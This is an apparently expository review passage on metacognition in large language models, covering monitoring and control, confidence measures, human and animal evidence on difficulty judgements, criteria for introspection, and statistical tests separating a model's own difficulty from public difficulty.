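# Metacognition in large language models: what their judgements of task difficulty show

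## Metacognition, and how a model could come to judge difficulty

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to guide them. Students use it when they skip an exam question that looks too hard or go back over an answer that feels wrong. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it too. Much of the evidence comes from asking a model how hard a task is, or how sure it is of an answer.

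Suppose a model reads two mathematics problems and rates their difficulty as 3 and 8 out of 10, and people give similar ratings. The model may have rated the second problem higher because it had trouble with it. In that case it judged its *own difficulty*, which is how likely this particular model is to fail. Or it may have learned from its training text that problems of this sort are hard, which requires no information about itself. It would then have judged *public difficulty*, which is how hard a task is for people, or for models in general. The two usually rise together, so agreement with human ratings does not show which one the model has judged.

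### Monitoring and control

Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, traces the word to the child psychologist John Flavell, who in 1979 defined it as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". Flavell thought of it as a branch of social understanding, in which a child who can attribute beliefs and abilities to other people can also attribute them to itself.

Most later work builds on a more mechanical account. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognition into an object level, which does the learning or remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, where it forms a judgement. Control is the flow back down, which starts, continues, changes or stops the object level's work. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. The object level has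 no model of the meta-level. Control by itself yields no information, so a system that regulates its own work also needs monitoring.

One of Nelson and Narens's experiments shows that monitoring can guide control and performance can still be poor. College students spent longer studying the items they had judged in advance to be harder. But when told to keep studying each item until they were certain to recall it, they later recalled only 49% of the items. For this reason Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, much as an optician might examine a telescope for distortions instead of trusting the view through it. The same approach should apply to the model's 3 and 8.

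Before learning starts, people can judge how easy an item will be. Nelson and Narens call these judgements "largely inferential" because there is no learning yet to monitor. During or after learning, people can predict whether they will recall an item later, or whether they would recognise an answer they can't recall now. After answering, they can say how confident they are. The predictions do not correlate highly with one another, so they probably draw on different information. A language model can similarly rate difficulty before any attempt, change course partway through a written chain of reasoning, and give a confidence figure after answering. Doing one of these well is weak evidence that the model does the others well.

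### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, the layers of the network compute long lists of numbers, the *activations*. From the final activations the network computes a score $f_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j)}$$

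The software picks one token, usually by drawing at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Every answer a model gives comes with probabilities that chatbot users never see. On a multiple-choice question, the model might put 97% of the probability on B or spread it almost evenly over four options. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes this spread as one of two common implicit measures of a model's uncertainty. The other is how often the model's answers agree when it is given the same question several times. With open-ended questions, researchers can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". These methods let an outside observer estimate the model's uncertainty, but they don't show whether the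 model itself uses the same information.

A stated rating is also a token, so the model assigns a probability to each rating it could give. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models to state better confidence figures by using the probabilities of all the possible numbers at the point where the model is about to complete the phrase "Confidence:". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over the possible digits to get a finer figure than the one the model prints. If our model gave probability 0.5 to the rating 8, 0.3 to 7 and 0.2 to 9, the average would be 7.9. The probability of writing "8" is different from the probability of solving the problem, and nothing in the architecture forces the first to track the second.

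Training has two broad stages. First the model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of human text, including what people have written about which tasks are hard. Later the developers have it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well, either because the answer is correct or because human raters prefer it. The model's own successes and failures shape it directly only in this second stage, which can also disturb the signals described above. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that training on human preferences can change a model's underlying probability distributions, and therefore the link between its internal uncertainty and its output.

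### Four routes to the same rating

The most deflationary explanation of the 8 is that the model is recalling what people have written about difficulty. Textbooks sort exercises by difficulty, competitions tend to put their hardest problems last, and forum users complain about particular topics. A model that has learned to continue such text can produce a plausible rating the same way it produces a plausible date for a battle. Liu and colleagues report the view that apparent metacognition in language models is generally a by-product of copying behaviour in the training data. People also rely on general beliefs. Proust describes "concept-based" monitoring, in which students judge their chances from theories and stereotypes about who is good at mathematics.

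A model could also judge difficulty from surface cues. Long problem statements, rare words and dense notation tend to go with hard problems, and a model can learn this correlation without having seen anyone discuss the particular problem. Surface cues can affect people's confidence too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) cites an experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which people saw words in large or small type and were more confident of remembering the large ones the next day. A confidence judgement can therefore match performance well or badly for reasons that have little to do with access to one's memory.

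A rating might instead draw on a by-product of answering. When a model has no firm answer, its token probabilities spread out and its sampled answers disagree. If the activations behind that spread also feed into the rating, hard problems will get high ratings. Steyvers and Peters point out a parallel with one theory of human confidence, in which people's confidence comes from how consistently the same answer comes to mind. Unlike recall and surface cues, this signal is specific to the model, so a model that is good at a notoriously hard kind of problem would have concentrated probabilities and should give a low rating.

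The most demanding possibility is that the model represents its own processing as uncertain. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, give the clearest statement of what this adds, using a person who must decide whether a display is moving left or right. In a *first-order* model, one internal signal does everything. Its sign determines the choice and its distance from zero determines the confidence. In a *second-order* model there are two signals, $X_{act}$ for the choice and $X_{conf}$ for the confidence, which are correlated but not identical. The confidence system does not see $X_{act}$. It has to infer it from $X_{conf}$, from the action $a$ that the person took, and from beliefs $\Sigma$ about how noisy the two signals are and how closely they are linked. Confidence is then the probability that the action matches the true direction $d$:

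$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{conf}, a, \Sigma)$$

Fleming and Daw contrast this inference about the decider with "a passive sensitivity to the difficulty of the decision". To make the inference, a person judges their own choice with the same calculation they would use to judge somebody else's.

In both designs, stronger evidence raises confidence when the choice is right and lowers it when the choice is wrong, so that pattern does not distinguish them. Their predictions about error detection do differ. With a single signal, confidence in a two-way choice can never fall below 50%, because any evidence that favoured the other option would have changed the choice. A second signal can bring confidence below 50%, which allows the person to notice a mistake. An intermediate design can also catch errors by keeping the first signal and adding fresh evidence about the display after the choice. A language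 model that has just written an answer is arguably in this position, since the network goes on to process the answer as new input. If it then catches a mistake, that could simply be because it has processed the problem a second time.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models. On a first-order account, a model's stated confidence is a readout of the probabilities of its answer tokens. On a second-order account, it comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Their experiments on Google's Gemma 3 27B favour the second account. But a model could evaluate that fit without representing how it produced the answer, so the results do not show that it represents its own processing. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense.

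### Functional and algorithmic metacognition

Much of the disagreement about metacognition in language models comes from mixing two standards. A system has *functional metacognition* if it carries information about its own likely success and uses that information in reports or choices, whatever the mechanism. It has *algorithmic metacognition* if it does this through a computation that represents its own first-order processing (the processing that is about the task), and not through that processing alone.

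| Source of the rating | What it tracks | Functional? | Algorithmic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of what people call hard | Public difficulty | No | No |
| Surface cues | Public difficulty, unless training has tied the cues to the model's own failures | Only in that case | No |
| By-products of answering | Own difficulty | Yes, if they affect the report or choice | No |
| A representation of its own processing | Own difficulty | Yes | Yes |

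Recall is marked "No" because the information in a recalled rating is not about this model. The rating will predict the model's failures to some extent, since models also tend to fail more often on problems that people find hard, but it would predict another model's failures about as well. Surface cues are a borderline case because of the second stage of training. A model could learn from thousands of its own attempts that it tends to fail on, say, problems with diagrams, and rate them accordingly. Like a person who knows from past exams that they are weak at geometry, it would then have real information about itself, stored in its weights, but it would not be monitoring anything while it worked.

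Functional metacognition is what matters for getting a model to abstain or ask for help at the right moments. The algorithmic question matters for claims about what kind of system the model is. It may also matter in practice on unfamiliar tasks, which offer fewer of the cues the model has learned to associate with failure.

There is no agreed definition of metacognition to settle which standard deserves the name. In psychology, Proust describes a dispute between monists, who hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only if the thinker explicitly judges itself to be uncertain, and dualists, who also include feelings such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. A monist would presumably not count a by-product of answering as metacognition. Researchers on language models use the word even more loosely. Liu and colleagues found no consensus on its meaning, and in many papers it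 meant little more than having a model reflect on an output and revise it. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) divides the field into work that tries to show that models have metacognitive capabilities and work that borrows human techniques such as self-reflection because they are useful. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, sets aside self-reports and tests whether models can use knowledge of their internal states strategically.

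In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) use "functional metacognition" in a different sense, for internal states such as awareness of being tested and self-assessed capability. They produced the capability state by telling a model either that it was a mathematical expert or that it was a small model prone to mistakes, then trained a simple classifier to identify the condition from the model's activations. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the classifier was already 90% accurate at the first layer, before the network could have done much work on the problem, so it was most likely detecting the wording of the prompt. That wording may well affect how the model behaves, but a representation of it is not an estimate of success in the sense used here.

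### Sensitivity and calibration

However a judgement is produced, it can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the actual rate of success. *Sensitivity* is how well the judgements separate the items a model gets right from the ones it gets wrong. A model that states 70% confidence on each of a hundred questions and gets seventy right is perfectly calibrated, but it has no sensitivity because its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give an example of the reverse. A person gets 60% of a quiz right, giving 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, far above her 60% accuracy, but her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

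The usual measure of sensitivity is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher difficulty rating, or a lower confidence, than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) applies it to difficulty ratings by labelling each item according to whether the model itself got it wrong. Suppose a model fails two problems that it rated 8 and 5, and solves two that it rated 3 and 6. The failure has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 0.75. The model that always states 70% scores 0.5. Calibration does not apply to ratings out of 10, because a rating of 8 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate.

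AUROC depends on how good the subject is at the task, a weakness that Fleming and Lau stress. Someone who guesses every answer cannot tell afterwards which answers were right, because those were right by chance. Comparing a strong model with a weak one therefore requires a correction, such as meta-d′. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Fleming and Lau assume tasks of roughly constant difficulty, so that differences in confidence and accuracy come from noise inside the subject. Most test sets for language models mix easy and hard questions, so a model that had only learned which problems people find hard could score well above 0.5.

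## What a test of self-monitoring has to rule out

When a language model's difficulty ratings rise and fall with people's, one possible explanation is that both come from self-monitoring. People rate a task as hard because they notice themselves struggling with it, so the model probably notices its own struggles too. This inference rests on the idea that similar outputs often have similar causes, which we also rely on whenever we credit other people with minds. Someone who argues this way needs to show only that self-monitoring is the best available explanation of the resemblance, not to prove it.

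If a language model's difficulty ratings resemble people's, that is evidence of self-monitoring only to the extent that the resemblance would be surprising without self-monitoring, and it would not be very surprising. Even if people's ratings came entirely from monitoring their own work, a model could reproduce them by recalling what people have written, without monitoring its own work. Recall is a less likely explanation when a child says a puzzle is hard, because the child has not usually read millions of other people's complaints about puzzles.

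The argument also needs its premise about people, which psychologists have tested.

### How people judge difficulty

Löffler, Zylberberg and colleagues (2023), in *Judging the difficulty of perceptual decisions*, showed 20 people two patches of flickering blue and yellow dots side by side. Participants chose the patch whose main colour would be easier to name, without having to name either colour. In the hardest patches half the dots were blue, and in the easiest about 82% were the same colour. When the two patches were equally difficult, people took about 2.0 seconds to choose between two of the hardest and 1.3 seconds to choose between two of the easiest.

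Psychologists often model such decisions as a running total. The brain adds up noisy evidence, with blue counting as positive and yellow as negative, and decides when the total reaches a threshold. Löffler and colleagues fitted four models of how people might get from two such totals, $V_1$ and $V_2$, to a judgement of difficulty. The most successful one ignores the signs and compares the sizes. A person picks patch 1 as the easier when

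$$|V_1| - |V_2| = B$$

and patch 2 when the difference reaches $-B$. This model gave the best fit for 12 of the 20 participants. One of its rivals, in which people pick whichever colour decision finishes first, wrongly predicts that two easy patches produce the fastest choices of all.

People might judge which patch is easier by deciding the colour of each and comparing how confident they are. A reviewer of the preprint raised this possibility, and *Judging the difficulty of perceptual decisions* tests it on three more participants, who each did 18 hour-long sessions. In some blocks, they knew in advance that both patches were mostly blue or both mostly yellow. They could then be fully confident about both colours, so comparing confidence should not have helped them find the easier patch. They still picked it 87% of the time, and slightly faster than without the hint. Because they might have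 imagined how confident they would have been without the hint, Löffler and colleagues also fitted a model that compares confidence. For all three participants, it fitted worse than the model that compares total evidence. Confidence grows faster than evidence, so people comparing confidence should choose between two easy patches much faster than these participants did.

Three people is a small sample, and every model compared assumed that people accumulate evidence. Löffler and colleagues still describe difficulty judgements as metacognitive, because the judgement takes the output of lower-level decisions as its input, so people do use their own processing. But comparing two running totals of evidence does not require them to represent how likely they are to be right, and that representation was what made the human judgements look like self-monitoring in a demanding sense.

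Before starting a task, people may not consult their own processing at all. Yildirim, Saeed and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk*, showed people photographs of wooden blocks before and after somebody had rearranged them, for example from a scattered pile into a tower. One group of 59 people rated how difficult the job would be, and another group of 60 estimated how long it would take. The researchers then predicted the ratings from two quantities. Effort, $E$, is the kinetic energy that a simulated humanoid robot would need to move the blocks. Risk, $R$, is the share of 100 physics simulations in which the finished structure falls over after small random shifts in the blocks' positions. The predicted rating is

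$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E(1 - R) + \beta_2 E R$$

where the $\beta$ values are weights fitted to the data. The combined model followed the ratings closely. Risk alone predicted difficulty better than effort alone did, and for time it was the other way round.

That formula includes nothing about the person giving the rating. Yildirim and colleagues point out that a task can be harder for one person than for another, and participants may well have imagined stacking the blocks themselves. Even so, a calculation about blocks and a generic builder was enough to reproduce much of what people said. In this respect, a model that rates a mathematics problem without attempting it is like a person judging from a photograph how hard a tower would be to build.

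Memory is a better place to look for self-monitoring, because people have memories they could inspect. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, contrasts two accounts of how people predict whether they will recall studied material. On the direct-access account, they inspect the strength of the memory trace. On the cue-utilisation account, which Koriat defends, they infer their chances from available cues. *Intrinsic* cues belong to the material, such as how closely two words are related. *Extrinsic* cues belong to the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. *Mnemonic* cues come from the learner's own processing, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

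If people could read trace strength directly, anything that strengthens the trace should raise their predictions of recall. In Koriat's experiments, repeating items or showing them for longer raised recall more than it raised the predictions. Koriat also describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which people studied word pairs until they had correctly recalled the related pairs twice and the unrelated pairs eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but they had predicted the opposite. They seem to have judged the pairs by how memorable such pairs generally are and given too little weight to how well they had learned these ones.

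Researchers have found that one person's predictions of their own recall are moderately good at predicting another person's recall. Koriat suggests that this is because people tend to find the same items difficult. A person's predictions can therefore match their own performance without depending on information that only they have. This is the public-difficulty problem, and it appeared in human experiments long before researchers asked language models for ratings.

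Inference from cues can still be a form of self-monitoring, because mnemonic cues are specific to the learner. Koriat found that with practice, people's predictions became better at separating the items they remembered from those they forgot. He attributes this to a shift from intrinsic towards mnemonic cues. The review *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* concludes that most of the evidence favours inference, though some brain-imaging studies support direct access, since regions active when people retrieve a memory are also active when they judge it.

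Ratings given after an attempt have more to do with the person's own experience. In three experiments, Hoch, Sidi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Mental Effort, Difficulty, and Confidence Appraisals in Problem-Solving*, asked people to rate either difficulty, their mental effort or their confidence after each logic or visual reasoning problem. Difficulty ratings predicted success about as well as confidence ratings did, but they followed response time more closely, and response time can be misleading. Hoch and colleagues cite an experiment by Kelley and Jacoby in which people solved anagrams after seeing some of the solutions in advance. They solved those anagrams faster, and their difficulty ratings followed the solving time. Because the ratings reflected each person's experience of solving the anagrams, they were a poor guide to how difficult the anagrams themselves were.

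The premise about people is true of some ratings and doubtful for others. People who have just tried a problem draw on their own processing when they rate it, at least through cues such as speed, but people who have only looked at it can judge much of its difficulty by thinking about the task. Even if a model's ratings matched people's perfectly, we wouldn't know which kind of human judgement the model had matched.

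### The dispute over animals

Researchers studying animal minds had the same problem without the complication of language. From the 1990s, J. David Smith and colleagues had rhesus monkeys classify boxes of pixels as dense or sparse, and gave them a third response that let them skip the trial. The monkeys skipped most often on boxes near the boundary between dense and sparse, where they made the most mistakes. A person in the same experiment would say they skipped because they felt unsure.

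However, the box was on the screen while the monkey decided. The monkey could have learned that boxes of a certain density seldom lead to food and that skipping them earns more reward, without knowing anything about itself.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment, *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, made that explanation harder to defend. Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from others. On some trials, the monkeys could decline the test in advance and receive a less attractive food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on information seeking in an Arctic fox, reports that the monkeys' accuracy fell as the delay grew, but stayed high even after long delays when they were free to decline. They also declined more tests after long delays.

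The last result is the most important. A monkey that had only learned to avoid long delays would have declined long-delay tests indiscriminately, and on those it did take, it would have scored no better than a monkey with no choice. To keep its accuracy up, a monkey had to decline the particular tests it was going to fail, which requires some information about the state of its memory on that trial beyond what could be inferred from the length of the delay.

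Peter Carruthers replied in 2008, in *Meta-cognition in animals*, that this still does not require a monkey to think about its own mind. Beliefs and desires vary in strength. A monkey with a weak memory of the picture only weakly expects food from the test, so it chooses the certain but less attractive food. On this account, the strength of the memory determines the choice, and the monkey never represents the memory as weak. Carruthers also allowed for a gatekeeping mechanism in some species, which holds back action when two competing plans are nearly equal in strength and triggers a search for more information.

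The gatekeeper seems to defenders of animal metacognition to be a second-order process, because it assesses the outputs of first-order cognition and changes what the animal does next. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, also argue that learned associations explain some of the field's important results poorly. Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive and that some of this metacognition appears to depend on introspection of private mental states. The disagreement is partly about what to call a gatekeeper and partly about mechanism. The question of mechanism is hard to settle because a weak memory and a representation of a weak memory lead to the same choices. Better opt-out experiments could distinguish the two accounts only if the accounts made different predictions.

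Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, draw a lesson for language models from this history. They say progress on animals ultimately required neural as well as behavioural evidence, and cite work by Kepecs and colleagues (2008) on the neural correlates of confidence in a decision.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense. These conditions correspond closely to the two stages of the argument about monkeys.

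The first requirement is *privileged access*. The model's report must depend on information in its internal states that an observer could not recover from the input alone. Otherwise, a correct self-report may be an ordinary prediction from the text, like predicting that a test given after a long delay will go badly.

The phrase "from the input alone" needs qualifying, because a model's activations follow from its weights and the text, so anyone with a copy of the weights could recompute them. The comparison has to be with an observer who lacks that copy, and researchers disagree about how capable the observer should be. Singh and colleagues describe two proposals. Binder and colleagues (2024) compare a model's predictions about its own behaviour with those of another model that has the same information. Song and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, requiring the model's report to be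 more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

The second condition, *second-order computation*, requires the report to come from representations that are about the model's first-order representations. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access can't establish this, because everything a language model does is a computation over its hidden states (its activations). One state can vary with another without being about it. For example, a model that classifies a film review as positive computes the answer from its hidden states, but nobody takes this to show that it introspects on its representation of sentiment.

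They explain the difference with *reflection* in programming languages. Ordinary code just computes with whatever data it has stored. Reflective code can also look up facts about that data, such as its type, and behave differently as a result. For example, an ordinary program might multiply a price by a quantity, while a reflective one could also detect that the variable named "price" contains text instead of a number, and stop. A language model always uses its hidden states in the ordinary way. To meet the second condition, it must also represent them in the reflective way.

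Accurate reports alone don't show that a model monitors itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds some threshold. If tampering reliably enlarges the state, the rule will reliably detect tampering. Its output would match that of a system that did monitor itself, even though the rule only compares a number with a threshold. Self-simulation can also produce accurate reports without self-monitoring. A model asked what the second letter of its answer to a question would be could work out the answer internally and read off the letter. An outside observer could not do this, but the model would only be processing the original question.

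Positive evidence of a second-order representation is hard to define, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation of another. Singh and colleagues list some properties that would strengthen the case, though they offer no direct criterion. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later processing should use that state as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer. What the state represents should also be separable from the cue that triggers it, so a supposed detector of tampering should not respond when the hidden state is large for a reason other than tampering.

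### A less demanding standard

One reply is that these conditions are too strict. Many philosophers think people know their own minds in ways that would not meet them. Carruthers himself holds that people learn about their own mental states largely by interpreting themselves, using the same inferential abilities they use to interpret others. Alex Byrne argues that we can answer the question "do I believe it will rain?" by thinking about whether it will rain. Neither method involves a dedicated faculty for inspecting one's own states. If human self-knowledge can work like this, it would be odd to deny that a model has self-knowledge when it forms accurate beliefs about itself in a similar way.

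Psychologists' disagreement over what counts as metacognition also matters here. Proust (2019) observes that the prefix "meta" suggests thinking about thinking, and that this is partly why some developmental psychologists have resisted the evidence for simpler forms of metacognition.

Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential notion is easier to satisfy, and that the researchers they criticise mostly define their targets functionally. They object to describing functional success with phrases such as "introspective awareness", which suggest something stronger. Both sides can be right, provided that nobody uses evidence for the weaker notion to support the stronger one. Even the weaker notion needs careful testing. For example, a hospital that wants a model to hand difficult cases to a doctor needs to find out whether the model can predict its own failures or only identify cases that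 doctors find hard.

### Five tests

The arguments so far suggest five things to check about a model's judgement of difficulty or confidence.

| Test | The judgement | A pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tracks the model's own errors | ratings unrelated to the model's success |
| 2 | still tracks them once public difficulty is controlled for | ratings that only repeat how hard the task is in general |
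| 3 | guides the model's choices | information that the model reports but does not use |
| 4 | changes when the internal state is changed and the text is not | ratings that depend only on what the text says |
| 5 | comes from a process separable from first-order processing | ratings that are only by-products of answering |

Tests 1 to 4 bear on functional metacognition, and test 5 bears on algorithmic metacognition.

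A model can usually pass Test 1 just by recalling people's opinions. A model that does so is like the monkey that skips the boxes near the boundary. To pass Test 2, a model must show that it has information about the particular case beyond what the public facts provide, as Hampton's monkeys did.

Test 3 matters because a model could give accurate ratings but not use them when making decisions. Researchers can test this by giving the model a choice with something at stake. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, for example, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate. Choices need the same control as ratings, since a model could delegate exactly the questions that everybody finds hard.

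For test 4, researchers can use steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations to change what it represents. The text stays the same, so any change in the rating must come from the change inside. This still doesn't establish self-monitoring, because a model that recalls "geometry problems are hard" also does so through its activations, and changing its representation of geometry will change the rating. Singh and colleagues point out more generally that such an effect shows that a representation influences behaviour, but not that the model has introspective access to it. For a convincing pass, researchers should change a state that affects the model's chance of success and find that the rating moves in the same direction as that chance. They should also check that the added vector hasn't simply made the model more likely to write a high number.

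Test 4 is in one way stricter than functional metacognition requires. A model that knows from training that it is weak at geometry can use this knowledge to ask for help, even if its rating doesn't change when it happens to be doing better at geometry.

Passing test 5 requires evidence that the judging process is separable from the answering process. Researchers might find that they can disrupt a model's confidence without changing its answers, or that its confidence follows a pattern that no single signal could produce, like the confidence below 50% in Fleming and Daw's analysis. Singh and colleagues treat separability as a practical sign of second-order representation, not as part of its definition, because some second-order theories don't require it. A model could therefore fail test 5 and still be second-order. A pass isn't conclusive either, since a separate process could be assessing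 the task again rather than monitoring the answering process. Separability is easier to investigate in language models than in monkeys, because researchers can observe and alter every step of a model's computation.

### Controlling for public difficulty

Most published evidence consists of correlations, so test 2 is often the one that matters most. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Suppose a model's ratings correlate 0.8 with public difficulty, measured by how hard people say each problem is, and its errors correlate 0.5 with public difficulty. Now imagine a rater with no access to itself, whose ratings are connected to its errors only through public difficulty. The correlation between its ratings and its errors would be the product of the two:

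$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

A rater with no self-knowledge would produce exactly this 0.40, but a researcher who reported the figure by itself might present it as decent evidence of self-knowledge.

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.50 instead. The partial correlation measures how closely ratings and errors go together after removing the part of each that public difficulty predicts. With $R$ for ratings, $E$ for errors and $P$ for public difficulty, it is

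$$r_{RE \cdot P} = \frac{r_{RE} - r_{RP}\, r_{EP}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RP}^2)(1 - r_{EP}^2)}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.19$$

Squaring 0.19 gives about 0.04, so the ratings account for roughly 4% of the variation in errors that public difficulty left unexplained. A correlation of 0.19 is much less impressive than 0.50, but it would still be interesting if it were real.

The correlation that remains between the model's difficulty ratings and its errors after controlling for human ratings might not show self-monitoring, because human ratings are a noisy measure of public difficulty. Controlling for them leaves some of the true public difficulty in both the model's ratings and its errors, which keeps the two correlated. The effect can be large. Suppose that 80% of the variation in the human ratings reflects true public difficulty and the other 20% is noise. The human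 ratings then correlate $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$ with true public difficulty. Correcting for the noise raises the model's correlation with public difficulty from 0.8 to $0.8 / 0.894 \approx 0.894$ for its ratings, and from 0.5 to $0.5 / 0.894 \approx 0.559$ for its errors. The product of the corrected correlations is 0.50, so a rater with no access to itself would produce the whole observed correlation, and the remaining 0.19 would come entirely from noise in the human ratings.

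Averaging over more human raters reduces noise in the difficulty ratings, but people may also be the wrong comparison. Language models fail at some things that people find easy, and a model can learn about typical model failures from its training text. Its ratings would then predict its errors better than human ratings do, even though they use no information specific to that model.

Comparing the model with a second model helps with both problems. The researcher asks the second model to predict, from the questions alone, which ones the first model will get wrong. The second model has read much the same text and can pick up the same surface cues, including some that no human rating captures. If the first model predicts its own errors no better than the second one does, there's little reason to think it has special information. If it does better, it may only be the better judge of difficulty,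 so the researcher should have each model predict both its own errors and the other's. The most telling result would be that each model predicts its own errors better than the other model can, because general skill at judging difficulty can't easily explain that. The two models need the same information, and an observer that has seen a record of the first model's past successes and failures is harder to beat.

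A failure on test 2 is harder to interpret than a pass. If a model's errors follow public difficulty almost perfectly, self-monitoring can add little to the prediction of those errors, and a model that monitors itself well will look the same as one that has only learned which questions people find hard. The most informative questions are therefore those on which the model does better or worse than people would expect.

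### What a pass would mean for consciousness

A model that passed all five tests would come close to having one of the properties that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) draws from scientific theories of consciousness. The paper treats these properties as indicators that make an AI system a stronger candidate for consciousness. The relevant indicator is "metacognitive monitoring", which distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. It comes from higher-order theories, which hold, roughly, that a mental state is conscious when the system is aware of being in it. Test 5 is the most relevant to this indicator, because a model could pass the first four with first-order signals alone. Even then, judging one's chances on a mathematics problem differs considerably from judging whether a perception is reliable, and the indicator is only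 as credible as the theory behind it. The paper also adopts the working assumption that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept every result from the five tests and still deny that the model experiences anything, and no further test of what the model does would settle the disagreement.

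## Difficulty ratings compared with human ratings and with the model's own errors

The simplest way to find out how hard a model judges a task to be is to ask it to rate the difficulty with a number. Psychologists have studied such ratings in people for more than a century. They call this *subjective scaling*, which means measuring how the apparent strength of an experience changes with the size of its cause.

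Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. He built on Ernst Weber's finding that people notice proportional differences, so that a gram matters more when added to ten grams than to a hundred. In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to lights and sounds directly, and argued for a power law instead. With $I$ for the intensity of the stimulus, $I_0$ for the weakest one a person can detect and $S$ for the sensation, the two laws are

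$$S = k \ln \frac{I}{I_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = k I^{a}$$

where $k$ sets the units and $a$ depends on the sense. Take three lights with intensities 1, 10 and 100. On Fechner's law, with suitable units, they produce sensations of 0, 1 and 2. On Stevens's law with $a = 0.5$, they produce 1, 3.2 and 10. Either way the scale is compressed: the sensation grows much less than the light does.

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Gunnar Borg, Oswald Bratfisch and Stanislav Dornic applied these methods to mental work by asking people how difficult test problems felt. Difficulty is hard to scale because it has no physical intensity, so researchers need a stand-in, such as the share of people who fail a problem or the time they spend on it.

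Researchers have since reported compressed, human-like scales for time and numerical magnitude in language models. It is tempting to read such a curve as a sign that the model has something like a human sense of magnitude, and perhaps of difficulty too. But the curve can also come from the data. According to the *efficient-coding* explanation, a system that can distinguish only a limited number of levels does best to place them where values are common. Suppose numbers appear in text with a frequency proportional to $1/x$, so that small ones are much more common than large ones. If the system uses all its levels equally often, the position of a number on its scale is

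$$S(x) \propto \int_1^x \frac{1}{u}\, du = \ln x$$

which is Fechner's law. The numbers from 1 to 10 get as many levels as those from 10 to 100. Nothing in this derivation refers to the system's own processing, so a compressed scale is not evidence of self-monitoring.

The shape of the curve also doesn't affect tests 1 and 2, which check whether a model puts tasks in the right order. Most of the studies below use rank correlations or AUROC, which depend only on order.

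### Agreement with students

A fair comparison with people requires difficulty data from real test-takers, which are scarce. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* uses four sets of exam questions with such data: 667 from the US medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and 1,338 reading and writing questions and 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The researchers gave 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked them to rate its difficulty. They computed the rank correlation between each model's ratings and the students' results.

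Agreement between the models' difficulty ratings and the human ratings averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.44, above the newer and more capable GPT-5 at 0.34. Agreement was closest on SAT mathematics, with an average of 0.41, and almost absent on the medical questions, at 0.13. The stronger models' ratings also clustered towards the easy end of the scale.

Some of the disagreement is noise. The researchers also told the models to imagine being a weak, average or strong student. No single role helped reliably, but averaging a model's ratings across the roles and the original prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* attributes the gain to averaging out inconsistency, not to the models successfully imagining students. Averaging over different models helped on SAT mathematics, where the correlation rose from 0.56 for the best model to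 0.66 for the best fourteen, then fell as weaker models were added. On the medical questions, adding models lowered the correlation from the start.

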